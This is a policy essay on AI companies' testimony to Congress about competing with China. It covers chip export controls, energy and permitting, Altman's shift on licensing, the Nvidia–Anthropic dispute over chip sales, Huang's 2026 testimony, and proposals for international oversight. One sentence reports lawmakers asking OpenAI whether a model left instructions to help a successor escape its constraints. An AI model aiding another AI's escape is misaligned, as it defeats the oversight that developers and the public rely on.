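| Exports | Spread American technology, but keep the main training sites at home | Simple rules that give allies access | Controls aimed at specific threats and agreed with allies | Drop numerical caps on chips; keep security standards |
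| Data | Training rules as permissive as those of other countries | No separate request | No separate request | Open government data to developers |
| Skills | Admit the best foreign researchers | Better technical education; high-skilled immigration | Training partnerships with government and universities | Half a million new electricians in ten years; AI training for everyone |
| Regulation | One light-touch federal framework | Consistent, thoughtful federal rules | The same rules across the country | Federal leadership, without heavy pre-approval |

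In 2025, companies wanted power stations as well as the research money, trained people and measurement they had asked for in 2016. *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025) partly explains why. Altman wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", so each equal step in intelligence requires multiplying the resources. If one step takes ten times the resources, two steps take a hundred times as much and three take a thousand. Developers who want steady progress therefore need enormous growth in chips and electricity.

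The same rule implies that a rival with a tenth of America's resources would be only one step behind, and might make up the difference with better algorithms. How much one step matters depends on another of Altman's claims, that the social and economic value of each added step grows extremely fast. He gave no evidence for this in his statement. If both claims are true, a country could spend a great deal for a short lead and still find it worthwhile.

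### How the witnesses connected their requests to China

Intrator connected China and electricity most plainly. He told the senators that failing to add power and speed up construction risked "ceding ground to international competitors, particularly China", whose coordinated planning could cut construction times from years to months (CoreWeave, 2025). He cited official figures that data centres used 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023 and might use 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028. He also listed Europe as a competitor, since the European Union planned to triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years.

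Smith told the senators about a more specific obstacle, the federal wetlands permit. He said it took 18 to 24 months, while Microsoft could usually get local and state permits within six to nine. Shortening the federal review to nine months would remove roughly a year of delay if everything else were ready. He added that America should never underestimate China's ability to build power stations, perhaps "more and faster than any other country". Energy is one of the better uses of the race argument because it concerns a real constraint and something China is good at. Still, Microsoft would want the permit sooner even if China had no AI industry. Senators would also have to consider possible harm to wetlands, which the witnesses did not discuss.

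Smith relied little on competition with China when he argued for more electricians, saying that Microsoft had hired thousands of them and the country did not have enough. He did cite China when arguing for research funding, writing that America had to accelerate public investment in science "to outcompete nations like China". He named the National Science Foundation, which funds much university research, as a good place to start. The administration was then proposing deep cuts to such funding. Altman, in his written answers, praised the foundation and university research without directly criticising the cuts. Su wrote that if federal money fell, private companies would have to provide more.

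Smith asked Washington to make more government data usable for training AI, and pointed out that China and the United Kingdom were already treating national data as an economic resource. Altman's request also covered private data. He told Cruz that American developers could fall behind if they had to train under rules "not competitive with the rest of the world". This was a milder version of the March copyright argument, and he did not name China.

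Su hardly mentioned China in writing. In *Testimony for the Record* (2025), she described a "global race" and asked for faster computing, open technical standards, domestic manufacturing, talent and workable export rules. She was more direct in person, telling the committee that countries unable to get American chips would take Chinese ones. Schatz later asked her in writing to name the greatest national security threat from China's use of AI. Su replied that AMD was "not in a position to identify or prioritize national security threats". That is a reasonable answer for a chip company, but it is odd given her statement that the race would shape national security for decades. AMD said that America must win but did not explain what losing would involve.

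The witnesses invoked China most when discussing exports, the subject on which they agreed most closely. In January 2025 the Biden administration had issued a rule that limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. President Trump planned to rescind it, and all four witnesses welcomed a change. Smith said that by imposing the caps, America had told 120 countries they could not count on it for technology they needed. He reminded senators of Huawei, the Chinese company whose subsidised telecommunications equipment spread through much of the developing world before America tried to persuade countries to remove it. He argued that whoever arrived first with AI would be similarly hard to replace.

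Smith told Cruz that the main factor deciding the race would be "whose technology is most broadly adopted in the rest of the world". About 18 percent of people live in China and 4 percent in the United States, so the contest was for the other 78 percent. Democratic senator Andy Kim asked Altman whether that was the right way to understand the race. Altman said adoption and infrastructure were closely connected and that he wanted "the whole world on the US stack", meaning everything from American chips to applications like ChatGPT.

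These claims about the diffusion race serve the interests of the companies that made them. Microsoft was building data centres in more than 40 countries, and AMD earns more if more countries may buy its chips. Altman acknowledged his own company's interest, saying he was "talking my book a little bit" when he argued that America should win at the level of products. The claims could still be correct. Huawei is a fair precedent, though a weaker one for software than for equipment, because customers can switch AI models far more easily than they can replace a telephone network.

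None of the four asked to sell the most advanced chips freely to China, though Cruz mentioned that Nvidia wanted American chips everywhere, "even in China". Altman accepted that some constraints would be necessary. Smith wanted safeguards against diversion and against use by the Chinese military.

Altman also described the race as a contest between political systems. He wrote that an American-led AI built on democratic values had to prevail over "an authoritarian one", again without naming China. OpenAI was then running a programme called OpenAI for Countries, which it described as a way to spread democratic AI. It offered to help other countries build data centres if they invested in Stargate, its $500 billion American infrastructure project.

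Schatz asked Altman in writing why the United Arab Emirates was a trustworthy partner. The Emirates is a federation of monarchies without competitive national elections. Altman answered that the country had spent years planning for AI, that American companies should not "sit on the sidelines", and that OpenAI's partnerships would meet American security standards. This is a coherent reason to do business there, but it concerns market share and security. It does not show that the customers on America's side of the race will be democracies, or that using an American model will make them more democratic.

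### How large the witnesses thought the lead was

Cruz asked each witness who was winning and how close China was. Altman said that American models were the best in the world and that it was hard to say how far ahead they were, "but I would say not a huge amount of time". Eric Schmitt, a Republican senator, later suggested that China was perhaps two to six months behind on language models and a couple of years behind on chips. Cynthia Lummis, another Republican senator, put the overall American lead at about six months. Neither senator gave a source, and Altman did not correct them.

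Su said America was ahead in chips, but that China was catching up because "there are multiple ways to do things". Intrator thought America was ahead in computing infrastructure and most vulnerable in its ability to build and power large projects. Smith said the race was close and would probably stay close. All four thought America was ahead, but each was measuring something different, and Smith had already argued that worldwide adoption would matter more than any of these leads.

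A short lead could justify urgency or make the effort look less valuable. If China can match an American model within months, the lead is worth pursuing only if those months bring a lasting benefit. Altman and Su both thought a short lead could bring one, at least commercially. Su described a cycle in which more users attract more developers, who improve the technology and widen the lead.

### Altman on regulation in 2023 and 2025

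In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for a new agency to license the most capable models. Two years later Cruz asked him how harmful it would be if America copied Europe and created "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous".

Many observers saw Sam Altman's 2025 testimony as a reversal of his 2023 testimony. In *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations* (2025), Sharon Goldman of *Fortune* called the new testimony "worlds away" from the old, noting that he had mentioned safety dozens of times in 2023 and hardly at all in 2025. In his 2025 written statement, Altman briefly said that AGI had to be safe to reach its full potential and that OpenAI tested its models relentlessly, but he did not ask for safety rules.

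Altman's other answers support a gentler reading, that he had refined his view. When Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman replied, "No, I think some policy is good". He said he had become more afraid of policy going too far as he "learned more about how the world works". He agreed with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, that regulation should depend on the level of risk, and he told another senator that outside testing was a critical part of OpenAI's process. Even in 2023 he had warned against slowing American industry too much. In the hearing transcript, Lima-Strong's *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness* (2025), Altman asks for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", which is compatible with substantial regulation.

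Altman's change of position on licensing is better described as a reversal. Requiring a licence before a company releases a model is a form of prior approval. Altman could have told Cruz that he opposed only heavy-handed prior approval and still favoured a narrow licence for the most powerful systems, but he did not. In his written answers, he still supported government testing but no longer called for the government to have the power to block a release. He praised OpenAI's work with the government's AI Safety Institute as a good model for a "voluntary partnership".

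His argument had also changed. In 2023 he had cited China as a reason to design regulation carefully. In 2025 he argued that developers need compute, algorithms and data, and that rules restricting any of these could make American products worse. People would then, he said, use a better product from a company under fewer restrictions. As an example of the effect of regulation, he said that OpenAI often released new features everywhere except the European Union and a few other places, because of the long process there.

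The longer prior approval takes, the more it would help China. If America led by four months, a one-month review would leave an American model three months ahead on release, while a six-month review would let a Chinese model of the same quality reach customers first. But engineers can work on the next model while officials review the last one, so even a slow review would hurt America more in the diffusion race than at the frontier. Chinese developers also face delays, because China requires security assessments and registration for many public AI services. None of the witnesses made these comparisons, and Schatz told them he knew of nobody on the committee who was proposing European-style approval.

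Smith had supported licensing for high-risk AI in 2023. He now agreed that pre-approval requirements could slow innovation, especially if states imposed them. But at the end of the hearing he said federal leadership on "product safety and pre-release reviews" would help the industry grow. He seems to have objected less to government review than to many governments reviewing the same product. Intrator had a similar worry about investment, because a data centre could lose much of its value if its state restricted what it could run.

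Three of the four witnesses said America needed its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to set AI standards. Altman said it did not, though he thought NIST could help. Cruz was suspicious of the idea and called standards "often code word for regulations". In his later written answers, Altman cited competition with China as a reason for the government to do more through NIST. He wrote that China had supported its companies in the bodies that wrote the rules for 5G mobile networks, and that NIST could give American companies similar support on AI.

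### Anthropic in June 2025

Jack Clark, by then a co-founder of Anthropic, testified on 25 June to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. He said he expected extremely powerful AI by the end of 2026 or soon after. He asked for tighter controls on chip exports, more money to enforce them, and more government capacity to test models for national security risks.

Clark had also changed his approach. When he testified for OpenAI in 2018, he named no rival country and doubted traditional controls. He was now speaking to a committee that exists to study competition with China, which probably explains part of the change. His request for testing was closer to Altman's praise for voluntary partnerships than to the licensing agency proposed in 2023. But he treated testing as part of winning, on the view that a lead is worth little if the leading country cannot tell whether its own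 systems are dangerous.

### AI companies and Congress in 2026

The Senate Banking Committee held a hearing on 11 June 2026 called "AI and the American Dream", with "American Dominance" in its subtitle. Senators made the race argument themselves. Quaggin (2026), in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*, quotes Jim Banks, a Republican, saying that whichever country led in AI would shape the global economy and "command the high ground in military power".

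The witnesses included David Feith, a former National Security Council official at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, and Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, according to IANS's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026). Neither represented an AI company. Feith said policymakers should be "very worried" about advanced chips reaching China, and he supported three bipartisan bills to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Myers West warned that AI companies and their partners had borrowed so heavily to build infrastructure that a downturn could hurt the pensions and jobs of people who had never invested in them. Her warning bears on the 2025 requests because building faster to win the race increases what the country could lose if demand disappoints.

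Later that month, witnesses at another hearing asked for investment in AI, robotics and chips. They warned that cuts to research could erode America's technological edge, Magnier (2026) reported in *US must innovate faster to counter China's tech rise, lawmakers told*. Greg Brockman had given the Senate a similar warning ten years earlier, but about failing to increase the research budget, not about cutting it.

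AI developers also tried to influence policy outside hearings. In July, Anthropic called for stricter export controls and argued that Chinese rivals were quickly closing the gap by distilling American models without permission, as Seth reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (2026). If Anthropic was right, China's progress depended partly on American progress, and faster American progress would also speed up Chinese rivals, which is a reason to protect models as well as chips.

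Meanwhile, OpenAI was the most supportive of bipartisan talks on legislation in the Senate Commerce Committee that September, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). OpenAI preferred a federal framework, as Altman had said in 2025, so it had a reason to want the talks to succeed.

In August, House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. They also wanted the heads of AI companies to testify under oath, but only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could make that happen (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*).

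## Why do chip sellers and AI developers draw opposite conclusions about selling to China?

Nvidia wants to sell at least its older chips to China, and Anthropic wants the government to stop it. Both companies justify their policy by saying America must win the competition with China.

### The case for selling

Jensen Huang made an unusually full case for selling in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argued the other side. David Sacks made much the same case as White House AI adviser. The argument has five steps:

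1. America wins if the world's AI runs on American technology.
2. A country that can't buy American chips will make its own. China is able to, because it has plentiful energy, a huge chip industry and about half the world's AI researchers.
3. Chinese developers will then design their models to run best on Chinese chips. Many of these models are free to download, so other countries will adopt them and buy the chips that suit them.
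4. Selling to China keeps its developers on American technology, and the revenue helps pay for research on better chips.
5. America should therefore sell chips to China, while keeping the newest ones and the largest supply for itself.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Sacks thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. Fortune (2025) reports that Huang had made a similar point in October 2025, calling it "a mistake" not to have China's researchers build on American technology.

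The claim that Chinese models could pull other countries towards Chinese chips depends on software. Developers program Nvidia's chips with a system called CUDA, and a model tuned for it needs extra work before it runs as well on another company's hardware. If Chinese developers tuned their models for Huawei's chips instead, a business in India or Kenya that wanted a free Chinese model would need Huawei's chips to run it at its best. Huang told Patel it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei first.

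Huang, like Brad Smith in 2025, cites Huawei's telecommunications equipment as a precedent. In CSIS's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), the transcript of a think tank event, he said that isolation had given Huawei a billion phone users to itself. Huawei grew large by serving them and then exported its equipment. Huang expects Chinese chip makers to do the same if American companies leave them the world's second-largest technology market.

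The argument about research money is weaker. Huang pressed Patel to accept that "any marginal sales for the American technology industry is beneficial", presumably in part because sales pay for research. Selling to China raises Nvidia's revenue if the company has chips to spare, but adds little if American customers would have bought the same chips. Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, said in a June 2025 debate that American companies' problem was supply, not demand (Mitchell, 2025, *US-China chip export debate highlights risks for AI leadership*). The argument works better for older chips, which may be easier to produce in extra quantities.

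### The case for withholding

Dario Amodei set out Anthropic's position in an essay on DeepSeek and export controls. He told the interviewer Jordan Schneider that he wrote it because newcomers to the subject had misread DeepSeek's low costs as a breakthrough, when the cost of AI had been falling all along. The company gave a longer version of its case in May 2026, in Anthropic's *2028* (2026). Its argument also has five steps:

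1. America and its allies win by having the most capable models, because these bring military and economic power and also attract customers.
2. Compute limits how capable a model can be. Chinese laboratories have talent, energy and data, but too few chips.
3. China can't make enough good chips for years, because it lacks the most advanced chipmaking machines and can't produce enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.
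4. A lead in compute grows. Laboratories with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and their models increasingly help to build the next ones.
5. Chips sold to China now would therefore shorten America's lead when it is worth most, so the government should tighten the controls.

Amodei's essay described two possible worlds, one in which only America and its allies have the most powerful AI and one in which China has it too. In a passage that 404 Media quotes, he wrote that AI may help make smarter AI, so "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He called well-enforced export controls the most important factor in which world we get. 404 Media objected that American and Chinese dominance are not the only possible outcomes. That is a fair objection to the essay's framing, but anyone who wants a third outcome still has to decide whether to sell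 China the chips.

The companies agree on more than their rhetoric suggests, and disagree mainly about what America should sell to China. Anthropic lists worldwide distribution as one of four fronts in the competition, though it ranks model capability first, and it wants the government to promote exports of American AI. It also accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. Huang told Patel that America should always have the best technology first and the most of it, and that nobody was proposing to ship everything to China.

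Anthropic also suggests that selling chips to China could help Huawei win customers elsewhere, which is what Huang wants to prevent. In the worse of the paper's two scenarios for 2028, Chinese developers at home use American chips that they have bought, smuggled or rented abroad. This frees Huawei to export its older chips to poorer countries, where they run cheap Chinese models. The scenario is hypothetical, but it shows that someone who cares only about the diffusion race could still oppose the sales.

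### The facts that would decide between them

The disagreement depends largely on how fast China can increase its chip production. In December 2025, Huang said that China's semiconductor industry was doubling every year, while the industry elsewhere grew by 20 to 30 percent. Anthropic cites a forecast, based on Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans, that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

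These claims are compatible. If Huawei doubled its output in 2027 but fell from 4 percent to 2 percent of Nvidia's, Nvidia must have quadrupled its own. If Nvidia instead grew by only 25 percent a year, Huang's figure for the industry outside China, Huawei would still need to double its output every year for about seven years to catch up from 4 percent. The forecast leaves out China's other chip makers, as well as Google and Amazon, which design their own AI chips. Anthropic's paper also includes an estimate that, with tighter controls, America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

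Patel said that Huawei's 910C chip performed a third to half as well as Nvidia's H200. Huang replied that China did not need to match America and that the Chinese simply used more chips. Cheap electricity makes inefficient chips less of a problem. This is a good answer about quality, but using two or three times as many chips only helps if China can make that many, and the forecast suggests it can't yet.

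He also argued that China already had enough compute to be dangerous. Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software, and had limited it to selected partners so that they could repair the flaws first. Huang said the model had needed only a "fairly mundane" amount of computing capacity, which was abundant in China. Patel accepted that a Chinese laboratory could eventually train such a model, but worried that more chips would let it do so sooner and run a million copies instead of a thousand. Huang did not really answer this. He agreed that it would be bad if China got such a model first, but said America should prevent this by staying ahead.

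The two sides also disagree about how much compute matters compared with algorithms. Huang thinks most advances have come from algorithms, which would make China's many researchers its main advantage. Anthropic attributes most past gains to compute, and says that finding better algorithms also takes a lot of compute.

Statements by Chinese executives mostly support Anthropic on this point. In the June 2025 debate, Gorman quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying, "Money has never been the problem for us", and that the problem was the bans on advanced chips. Anthropic's paper quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying controlled American chips "huge, really huge". These statements are fairly persuasive because they give Washington a reason to keep controls that the executives presumably don't want. Still, a company that is behind its competitors may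 find it convenient to blame a chip shortage.

The size of America's lead is harder to interpret. Huang estimated it at about six months in December 2025, and Anthropic said it was "at least several months" in May 2026. At the 2025 debate, the technology strategist Paul Triolo said that most experts thought Chinese companies were only three months behind, and that export controls had forced those companies to cooperate and innovate. Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have stayed close through chip smuggling, chips rented abroad and distillation, and that America could be 12 to 24 months ahead if those routes were closed.

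This reply would make almost any gap seem to support the controls, because a large gap would show that they work and a small one would show that they need tightening. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a critique of the paper in the ChinAI newsletter, accuses the company of being unwilling to consider contradictory evidence. Anthropic could answer the charge by saying in advance how large the lead should be if the controls work. Its figure of 12 to 24 months is a start, though it depends on the government closing the loopholes.

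Huang is right only if buyers also become dependent on American chips. Patel pointed out that Tesla and Apple had sold excellent products in China for years without locking in their customers, and that Chinese carmakers and phone makers were now dominating. Huang said computing was different because drivers can easily switch to another make of car, but people rarely abandon a type of processor once they have a lot of software written for it.

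Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, so an expert laboratory can clearly switch between suppliers. A hospital or small business with no chip engineers might find it much harder. The evidence from China is mixed. According to press reports that Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. They have gone to some trouble to keep using Nvidia, as Huang would expect, but the same chips help them compete with American developers.

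The Chinese government can also prevent dependence on American chips. Huang joked in December 2025 that Nvidia might be the first company in history to be banned by both sides. America's past export controls give Beijing good reason to fear relying on these chips. If it discourages companies from buying them for that reason, an offer to sell more will not remove the fear.

Even if every sale gave China more compute at first, selling could leave it with less later, because Chinese chip makers would have fewer customers and might grow more slowly. Suppose China makes 10 units of compute in the first year, and its output doubles every year without American chips. If America sells it 20 units a year, Chinese output grows by only 50 percent a year. In the fourth year, China would then get about 54 units with the American sales, compared with 80 without them.

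| Year | New compute in China if America withholds | New compute in China if America sells |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 20 | 35 |
| 3 | 40 | 43 |
| 4 | 80 | 54 |
| 5 | 160 | 71 |

In this example, selling gives China more new compute for three years and less from the fourth year on. Both companies could be right, but about different periods. Anthropic expects AI to transform the world by 2028, so it cares most about the early years. Huang is thinking about which chips the world will use over the long term. When Patel spoke of "a few critical years", Huang asked which years those were. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent as "a distraction", according to Transformer. The abilities of Mythos make a short time horizon harder to dismiss.

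If American sales did not slow Chinese chip makers at all, selling would give China more compute in every year. Huang told Patel that the controls had sped up China's chip industry. Anthropic notes that Beijing's largest programmes to build up the industry began years before the controls, and the cloud executive it quotes dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's push for self-sufficiency. Neither side has measured the most important number, which is how much American sales change the growth rate of China's chip industry. Without it, the evidence from 2026 supports withholding chips for the next few years but is much less conclusive about the 2030s.

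### The companies' interests

Nvidia would profit directly from selling to China. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, describes the country as about 40 percent of the world's technology industry, and said in 2025 that Nvidia could not replace the Chinese market by growing elsewhere. The blogger thezvi wrote in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* that Huang was "doubtless talking his agenda and book".

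Anthropic would profit if chips were withheld from China. Chinese laboratories compete with it, often by offering cheaper models, and they could compete better with more chips. Anthropic also needs a lot of compute, so it may benefit from having fewer customers to compete with for it. Huang complained to Patel that America was giving up the Chinese market "all for the benefit of one company". He didn't name the company, but they had been discussing Anthropic's model.

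Not every company that develops AI takes Anthropic's side. Transformer reports that a trade group representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has opposed tighter controls. All three companies develop models, but Amazon and Microsoft also rent out computing power around the world, and Amazon designs chips. Transformer discloses that its main funder has close links to Anthropic.

Given their interests, Nvidia would probably favour sales and Anthropic would probably favour controls even if the facts were different, so a company's position is weak evidence that the position is right. Its interest does not make its argument wrong, however. Huawei's output in 2027 will be the same whether or not Nvidia hopes to sell in China. Readers can still check the premises, but they should be more careful about claims that only the company can check, such as what Nvidia knows about its customers or how much of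 China's progress Anthropic attributes to copying its models.

People with no chips or models to sell also disagree about the controls. Feith (2026) supported them in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*. At the 2025 debate, the former diplomat Susan Thornton argued that blocking China could hurt American companies and alienate allies. She also argued that it could increase the danger of a war over Taiwan, where most of the best chips come from, a danger that neither company says much about.

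### Huang's testimony in December 2026

Huang had to defend Nvidia under oath before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He had declined to appear in June, offering lawmakers a tour of the company's headquarters, according to TNW's *Jensen Huang won't testify before the Senate on Nvidia's China chip sales*. By December, senators from both parties wanted to know how restricted chips had reached China and whether some had gone through Megaspeed, a Singapore company.

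In his written statement, Huang gave three principles for American leadership. The first two are that the world should use American technology and that America should have priority for the most advanced chips. The third is that open models are important to America's "freedom to innovate", because researchers can examine and improve them.

The first two principles conflict when chips are scarce, because spreading American technology means supplying foreign customers and putting America first can mean making them wait. Nvidia also benefits from support for open models, since anyone who downloads one needs chips to run it. Huang had said a year earlier that China was "way ahead on open source", so encouraging open models would not necessarily favour American ones.

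The statement did not argue for selling to China. Huang mentioned "earnest policy debates" about how America should approach China, and wrote that the government sets policy and Nvidia must comply. He was much bolder in April, when he told Patel that giving up the Chinese market harmed national security.

He also admitted that he had devoted himself to engineering and building the company, and "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics". This is a little surprising, because he had spent much of the previous year telling Washington how to compete with China. He had thought a lot about the geopolitics of market share, but he seems to have underestimated how hard China and others would try to get chips they weren't allowed to buy, since he wrote that the company now saw their possible methods more clearly.

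Huang described several remedies. Nvidia had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board had set up a committee on national security and export controls. It had also developed Fleet Intelligence, a technology that helps verify where its chips are. Mollman and Feldman reported that he told the senators some customers and countries might not accept the technology. He said in writing that no company could stop smuggling alone.

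The senators used the race argument against Huang. In the transcript by Hendrix, Tim Scott said that losing the race "is not an option", and that if advanced chips are going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren said that Huang had spent years increasing his company's profits "by putting America's national security at risk". Companies had been telling Congress since 2018 that restricting them would help China, but Scott and Warren argued that a company needed more restriction because it was helping China.

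Katie Britt, a Republican, asked why Huang supported selling some chips to China if he accepted that Beijing was a threat. He said that older American technology should be allowed to compete abroad if the government permitted it. Britt called this "totally unacceptable", but she did not address his reason for this limited policy, which was that Chinese companies would otherwise take the market. Huang also didn't explain to her why older chips would be harmless. He had told Patel that developers had trained most of today's models on Hopper, an older generation of Nvidia chips, which suggests that older chips are still powerful.

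Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, cited Huang's own principle that America should come first and asked why Nvidia had sold chips to Megaspeed when American companies had been "clamoring" for them. Huang replied that America was a large part of the world's computing market but not all of it (Decoding Fox News, 2026, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee*). His answer explains why Nvidia has foreign customers, but not why it would supply one while American companies were waiting.

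Warren had raised the same issue a year earlier, when she asked why Nvidia wanted "to favor Chinese manufacturers over American companies" (Brown, 2025). In a statement published by the Senate Banking Committee, she has also accused Huang of lobbying against the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chip makers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. If Warren is right, Huang opposed a bill that would have written something close to his own second principle into law. He could consistently favour the principle and oppose the bill, for example because it would delay sales when no American buyer was waiting, but he would need to explain his reason.

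Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, quoted Huang's argument from a May 2025 call with investors that "shielding Chinese chipmakers from U.S. competition only strengthens them abroad". According to Decoding Fox News's transcript of the third hour, he later told Huang, "You sold us out just to keep that stock market high". Gallego was attacking Huang's motive, but even if he was right about it, Chinese chip makers might still grow stronger without American competition.

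The evidence about diversion was more damaging to Huang's case. He said he now believed that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips into China, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal* reported that he still had "great confidence" that Nvidia's own customers were not sending them there. A Justice Department official told *Newsweek* the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

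Andy Kim, a Democrat, asked how Nvidia oversees companies that rent out its chips, including to customers who might have links to China's military. Huang said those customers weren't his, and that "knowing your end users is a real problem for the world, for us". His case for selling depends on America being able to send China older chips and keep the newest for itself. If Nvidia often can't tell who is using its newest chips, America has less control over who uses them than his argument requires.

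## What have the same companies said about a shared global effort?

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have both told Congress that America should stay ahead in AI. They have also proposed, mostly outside Congress, that rival companies or countries do part of the work together. The loosest form of cooperation is open science, in which laboratories publish their results for anyone to use. Shared safety rules require more, because rivals have to accept the same limits and let someone check that they comply. In joint development, rivals would build the most powerful systems together.

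### OpenAI's promise to step aside

The Charter that Clark attached to his House testimony in April 2018 committed OpenAI to stop competing with and start assisting any careful project with similar values that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI said it would work out the details case by case, but that a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

OpenAI promised joint development only near the end of the race. Until then it meant to compete, because it thought it had to be at the cutting edge to influence how AI affects society. The promise also did not cover a close race that OpenAI expected to win. If OpenAI believed it was three months ahead of an equally careful rival, it had no obligation to that rival, even though both would be under pressure to skip safety tests.

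OpenAI expected that as it published less of its other research, sharing its work on safety, policy and standards would matter more. This is an early version of the idea that companies should cooperate on safety and compete on capability. In 2016, Greg Brockman had advised the Senate that companies should share basic research too.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, mentions the promise again, along with a cap on shareholders' returns meant to reduce the temptation to take dangerous risks. The company's new principles of April 2026 left the promise out (Euronews, 2026). In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote instead that OpenAI expects periods when it must work with governments, international agencies and other AGI developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". In one respect this goes beyond the Charter, because it implies that OpenAI might have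 to wait even if it were ahead. But Altman did not say what would trigger such a period or who would decide that a problem was serious enough.

### An atomic energy agency for AI

Altman suggested an international agency to the Senate on 16 May 2023. Six days later, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which he wrote with Brockman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, described one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that countries do not turn civilian material into weapons. The AI agency would have authority over any project above a set level of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies could begin by voluntarily following some of the rules it might later impose, and individual countries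 could then adopt them. Less capable models would need no licences or audits.

The three men also wanted the leading developers to coordinate, and gave two examples. Major governments could set up a joint development project that many existing efforts would join, or everyone could agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. OpenAI had suggested such a limit three years before the heads of several AI companies called for something similar.

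The IAEA is an imperfect precedent for an agency overseeing superintelligence. Its compulsory inspections fall mainly on countries without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to open. An agency for superintelligence would have to inspect the leading developers, most of which were American companies. Altman did not ask for the agency when he returned to the Senate in May 2025.

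### Amodei's entente

Amodei proposed a narrower kind of sharing in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, through an alliance of democracies that he called an entente. The allies would seek a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing the supply chain, building quickly and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from rivals. They would use AI to gain military superiority. They would also offer its benefits to more and more countries in return for support, until the remaining holdouts were so isolated that they would be better off accepting the same bargain.

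Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology, which led to the creation of the IAEA. Altman drew on the same history, but he wanted inspectors to check every powerful project, while Amodei wanted one side to hold the technology and set the terms for sharing it. The entente involves close cooperation among allies, and perhaps joint development, but it offers everyone else only a conditional share of the benefits, and its approach to China starts with export controls.

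Anthropic has argued for that restrictive half of the plan before Congress. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said that of the factors America could control, access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important one that might let China close the gap. He added that in September 2025 Anthropic had become the only frontier developer to refuse its models to companies majority-owned by entities in restricted regions such as China, wherever in the world those companies were.

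In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that the strategy harms American security whatever one thinks of China. His main reason is that nobody yet knows how to control AGI, so whoever builds it first could lose along with everyone else. Amodei could answer that a lead gives the leader time to solve the control problem, but a lead does so only if the leader slows down to use it.

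A critic in the magazine Current Affairs calls Amodei's view of international relations "shockingly simplistic" and fears what the Trump administration would do with such powerful AI. This is a serious problem for the entente, because the allies would gain military superiority before the rest of the world had agreed to anything.

### Calls to slow down in 2026

In a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that the first government actions on AI were at least a year behind the technology, and he called for collective action around the world. But according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he also treated AI as a strategic weapon of nation states, while Anthropic asked for binding audits of frontier models.

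Anthropic separately said that a pause would be useful only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions and each could verify that the others had stopped. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues that there is too little time to build such a system. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai points out that these requirements make both American and Chinese participation essential. The requirements also let Anthropic support a pause in principle without having to stop anything until its rivals do.

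More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI labs, including Amodei, then signed a statement in July asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the objections that followed, including that the statement was naive about China. Critics also said the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves. That criticism is unfair to most of the signers, who do not run their companies, but it is reasonable to put it to Amodei.

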